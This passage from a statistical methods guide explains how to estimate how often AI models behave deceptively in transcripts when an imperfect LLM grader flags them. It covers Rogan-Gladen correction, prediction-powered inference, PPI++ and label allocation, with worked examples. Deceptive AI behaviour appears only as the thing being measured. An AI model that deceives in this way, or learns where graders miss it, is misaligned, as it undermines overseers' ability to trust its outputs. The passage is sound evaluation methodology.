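| Specificity | 19 of 20 | 75% to 99.9% | 0% to 8.8% |

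Specificity matters most because almost all the transcripts are honest. Per thousand transcripts, a one-point change in specificity adds or removes nearly ten false alarms, while a one-point change in sensitivity adds or removes only about a third of a flag, because only about 35 of the transcripts are deceptive. If specificity is 92% or lower, false alarms alone could account for every flag, and the corrected rate is zero.

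Most of the uncertainty comes from one or two labels. If the true specificity is 95%, the 20 honest transcripts will include no false alarms 36% of the time, one 38% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. If the other figures stay the same, the corrected rate would be 8.9% with no false alarms, 3.5% with one, and zero with two or more. The corrected rate's typical error is about 3.8 points, compared with 4.6 for the uncorrected 8%, so the forty labels reduce the error only slightly.

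*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had even fewer labels. On one data set, its estimate of specificity rested on three cases, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Adding labels reduces the uncertainty only slowly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often scientific reviewers made similar points, with a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94. The exact interval for that specificity is 91% to 99%, which in our example would still not rule out a true rate of zero.

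The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags transcripts with and without the behaviour equally often. The correction divides by J, so it magnifies every error when J is small. In the biology comparison described earlier, Fiedler estimated J at 0.09 for one judge's verdicts on Gemma's answers, with an interval that included zero, so the corrected accuracy could be almost anything from 0 to 100%. He recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low.

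Low sensitivity causes a different problem. According to *Catching One in Five* (2026), a flagged share near zero is uninformative about the true rate. This is right if the grader might miss every case of the behaviour. But if a team knew that the sensitivity was 20%, it could still conclude from zero flags in 1,000 transcripts that the true rate was below about 2%.

### An interval for the corrected rate

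The table above varies one quantity at a time, but a published interval should allow for all three. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a method from veterinary statistics. It first adds one success and one failure to the counts for sensitivity and specificity, and about two of each to the count of flags. This prevents a perfect score on a few labels from counting as certainty. With n transcripts graded, m₁ labelled positives and m₀ labelled negatives, the standard error of the corrected rate is then approximately

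√[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / J,

where f is the share flagged, sp the specificity and se the sensitivity. The method also shifts the centre of the interval slightly and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1.

In our example, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 11.7%. It includes both zero and the uncorrected 8%, so the team can't tell whether the grader's rate is too high.

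Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70%, 1,000 graded cases and 200 labels. They tried 21 true rates from 0 to 100% and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. The corrected intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate tested, but intervals around the uncorrected share almost never did, except at a few true rates. The main problem in our example, which has only 40 labels, is that the interval is too wide to be of much use. It still contains the true rate roughly 98% of the time if the true values equal our estimates.

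### Which transcripts to label for the correction

The standard error formula also shows how to divide the labels. In our example, specificity accounts for about 97% of the variance, so most labels should go to honest transcripts. When sensitivity and specificity are both high, Lee and colleagues find that the interval is shortest if

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/f − 1) × √[(1 − sp) / (1 − se)].

They suggest starting with about ten transcripts of each kind, estimating the error rates, and then using the formula to decide how to split the remaining labels. In our example, the formula gives about eight honest transcripts for every deceptive one. The pilot already includes ten deceptive transcripts, so the team would label twenty more honest ones and finish with thirty honest and ten deceptive. This reduces the standard error from 5.6 to 4.6 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 210 honest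 transcripts.

A team can't choose transcripts by their true label before someone has read them, so it may have to build the labelled set from planted examples of deception and transcripts from models it trusts to be honest. The correction allows this because the labelled set doesn't need to have the same rate of deception as the new transcripts. When Lee and colleagues varied the rate in the labelled set from 25% to 75% and held the test rate at 50%, the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, unlike the alternatives.

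However, sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both sets. Planted deception may be easier to spot than natural deception, and if so, the team will overestimate sensitivity. If the trusted model's honest transcripts are unusually plain, the team will overestimate specificity too, which is the more serious mistake when deception is rare.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The team labels a random sample of the transcripts it wants to know about, measures the grader's average error on them, and subtracts that error from the grader's average on the rest:

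estimated rate = average verdict on unlabelled transcripts + average of (outcome − verdict) on labelled ones.

Suppose the team labels 40 of the 1,000 transcripts at random. The grader flagged 4 of them, but only 2 of the 40 are deceptive, so it overestimated the rate by 5 percentage points. It flagged 76 of the other 960, or 7.9%. Subtracting the overestimate gives an estimated rate of 7.9% − 5% = 2.9%. The grader's stated probabilities can replace its verdicts, and they need not be calibrated, because the subtraction removes their average error.

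The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the grader is. Its precision depends on how much the difference between outcome and verdict varies from transcript to transcript. In our example, the grader is wrong about 5.2% of transcripts while only 3.5% are deceptive, so the correction is noisier than a simple count of the deceptive transcripts in the sample.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight. A weight of 0 removes that contribution, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best weight is close to the covariance of outcomes and verdicts divided by the variance of the verdicts, which is about 0.38 here.

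| Method | Labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 40 at random | 2.9 points |
| PPI | 40 at random | 3.6 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 40 at random | 2.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 20 deceptive, 20 honest | 5.6 points |

These figures make PPI++ look better than it would be in practice, because the team has to estimate the weight from the same forty labels. With a true rate of 3.5%, there is a 24% chance that the sample contains no deceptive transcripts. In that case, the estimated weight and the estimated rate are both zero.

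### How many labels can a grader save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on what any such method can achieve. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the outcomes, an unbiased method can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

however many transcripts the grader reads. The limit applies to methods that use only the verdicts and labels, not the content of the transcripts. In our example ρ² is 0.33, so forty labels can be worth at most sixty. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same result as a rule of thumb, that a grader reduces the number of labels needed by a share of about ρ². Its formulas matched simulations well except with fewer than 20 labels.

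Dorner and colleagues also show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the grader agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model gets a good score. The grader can then save at most half the labels. In a safety test, where a good score means a safe response, a grader can therefore save more than half the labels only if its error rate is lower than the rate of unsafe behaviour. This is hard to achieve when the behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves in 1% of transcripts, a grader with 98% accuracy doesn't meet the condition.

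High agreement does not guarantee that a grader will reduce the number of labels needed either. If 1% of transcripts are deceptive, a grader that flags a random 1% of all transcripts agrees with the true labels 98% of the time, and its average matches the true rate. But its flags are uncorrelated with the outcomes, so estimating the rate takes as many labels with the grader as without it.

In experiments with models from 2024 and earlier, a judge could replace less than half of the labels needed, except when strong models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. It also helps somewhat on our original forty transcripts, where the correlation with the outcomes is 0.30 for verdicts and 0.36 for stated probabilities. Adding the verdicts to the forty labels could make the estimated rate at most as precise as one from 44 labels alone, and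 adding the probabilities could make it at most as precise as one from 46.

Estimating the weight cancels part of such a small gain. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate when PPI++ does worse than the human labels alone. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.16 for forty labels. Using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the interval also tends to make the interval too narrow. Using each half of the labels to choose the weight for the other half avoids this, but raises the required correlation to 0.24. For yes-or-no outcomes, the threshold depends on the rate and on the grader's errors. In one of their examples, PPI++ was the best method across the whole plausible range with 50 labels, but no method was with 20.

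Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested these methods with a realistic number of labels. They used human votes on which of two models gave the better response, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. For each of three pairs of models, they treated a random 10% of the votes (41 to 49) as labelled, and repeated this 1,000 times. PPI++ gave 90% intervals that were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. Ordinary PPI gave intervals 35 to 44 points wide, and Rogan-Gladen gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide.

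By our calculation, using the labelled votes alone would have given 90% intervals about 24 to 26 points wide and worked at least as well as the best correction. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so no method could have gained much from them.

### When to report the human labels alone

Human labels alone are better when the grader makes too many errors for the rate being estimated. Lee and colleagues calculate when this happens for the Rogan-Gladen correction, assuming that sensitivity and specificity are equal, that the labelled cases are a random sample, and that both the labelled and graded sets are large. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the corrected estimate is more precise than the labels alone only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. If they are both 95%, the lower limit falls to about 6%. For the correction to help at a true rate of 3.5%, they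 would both have to be about 97%. If they are 85% or lower, the correction does not help at any true rate.

Suppose a team labels forty random transcripts and finds one deceptive. The exact interval for the true rate is 0.1% to 13%, about as wide as the Rogan-Gladen interval of 0 to 11.7%. It requires no assumptions about the grader, and the team doesn't have to find twenty deceptive transcripts first. When the behaviour is rare and the grader's specificity is uncertain, the team should report the exact interval. It can also publish the grader's 8% as the share of transcripts flagged, but not as the rate of deception.

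PPI++ is worth considering when the labels are a random sample, the behaviour is fairly common and other data show that the grader correlates well with expert labels. As with calibration tests, the team should choose the method before it sees the results. If the team deliberately labelled a larger share of the high-scored transcripts, it needs the weights from the earlier section on planned samples, whether or not it uses the grader's verdicts.

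A grader can still help when a team needs only a minimum rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects published rates by multiplying the share of transcripts flagged by the share of flags that humans confirm. In our example, the team could label 40 of the 80 flagged transcripts. If 16 are deceptive, the confirmed share is 40%, with an exact interval of 25% to 57%, so flagged deceptive transcripts make up about 2.0% to 4.5% of the whole set. This range is much narrower than either interval above, but it leaves out any deception the grader missed, so the overall rate could be above 4.5%. The lower end is still good evidence that at least 2% of the transcripts are deceptive. To put an upper limit on the overall rate, the team would also have to label a random sample of the 920 transcripts that the grader passed.
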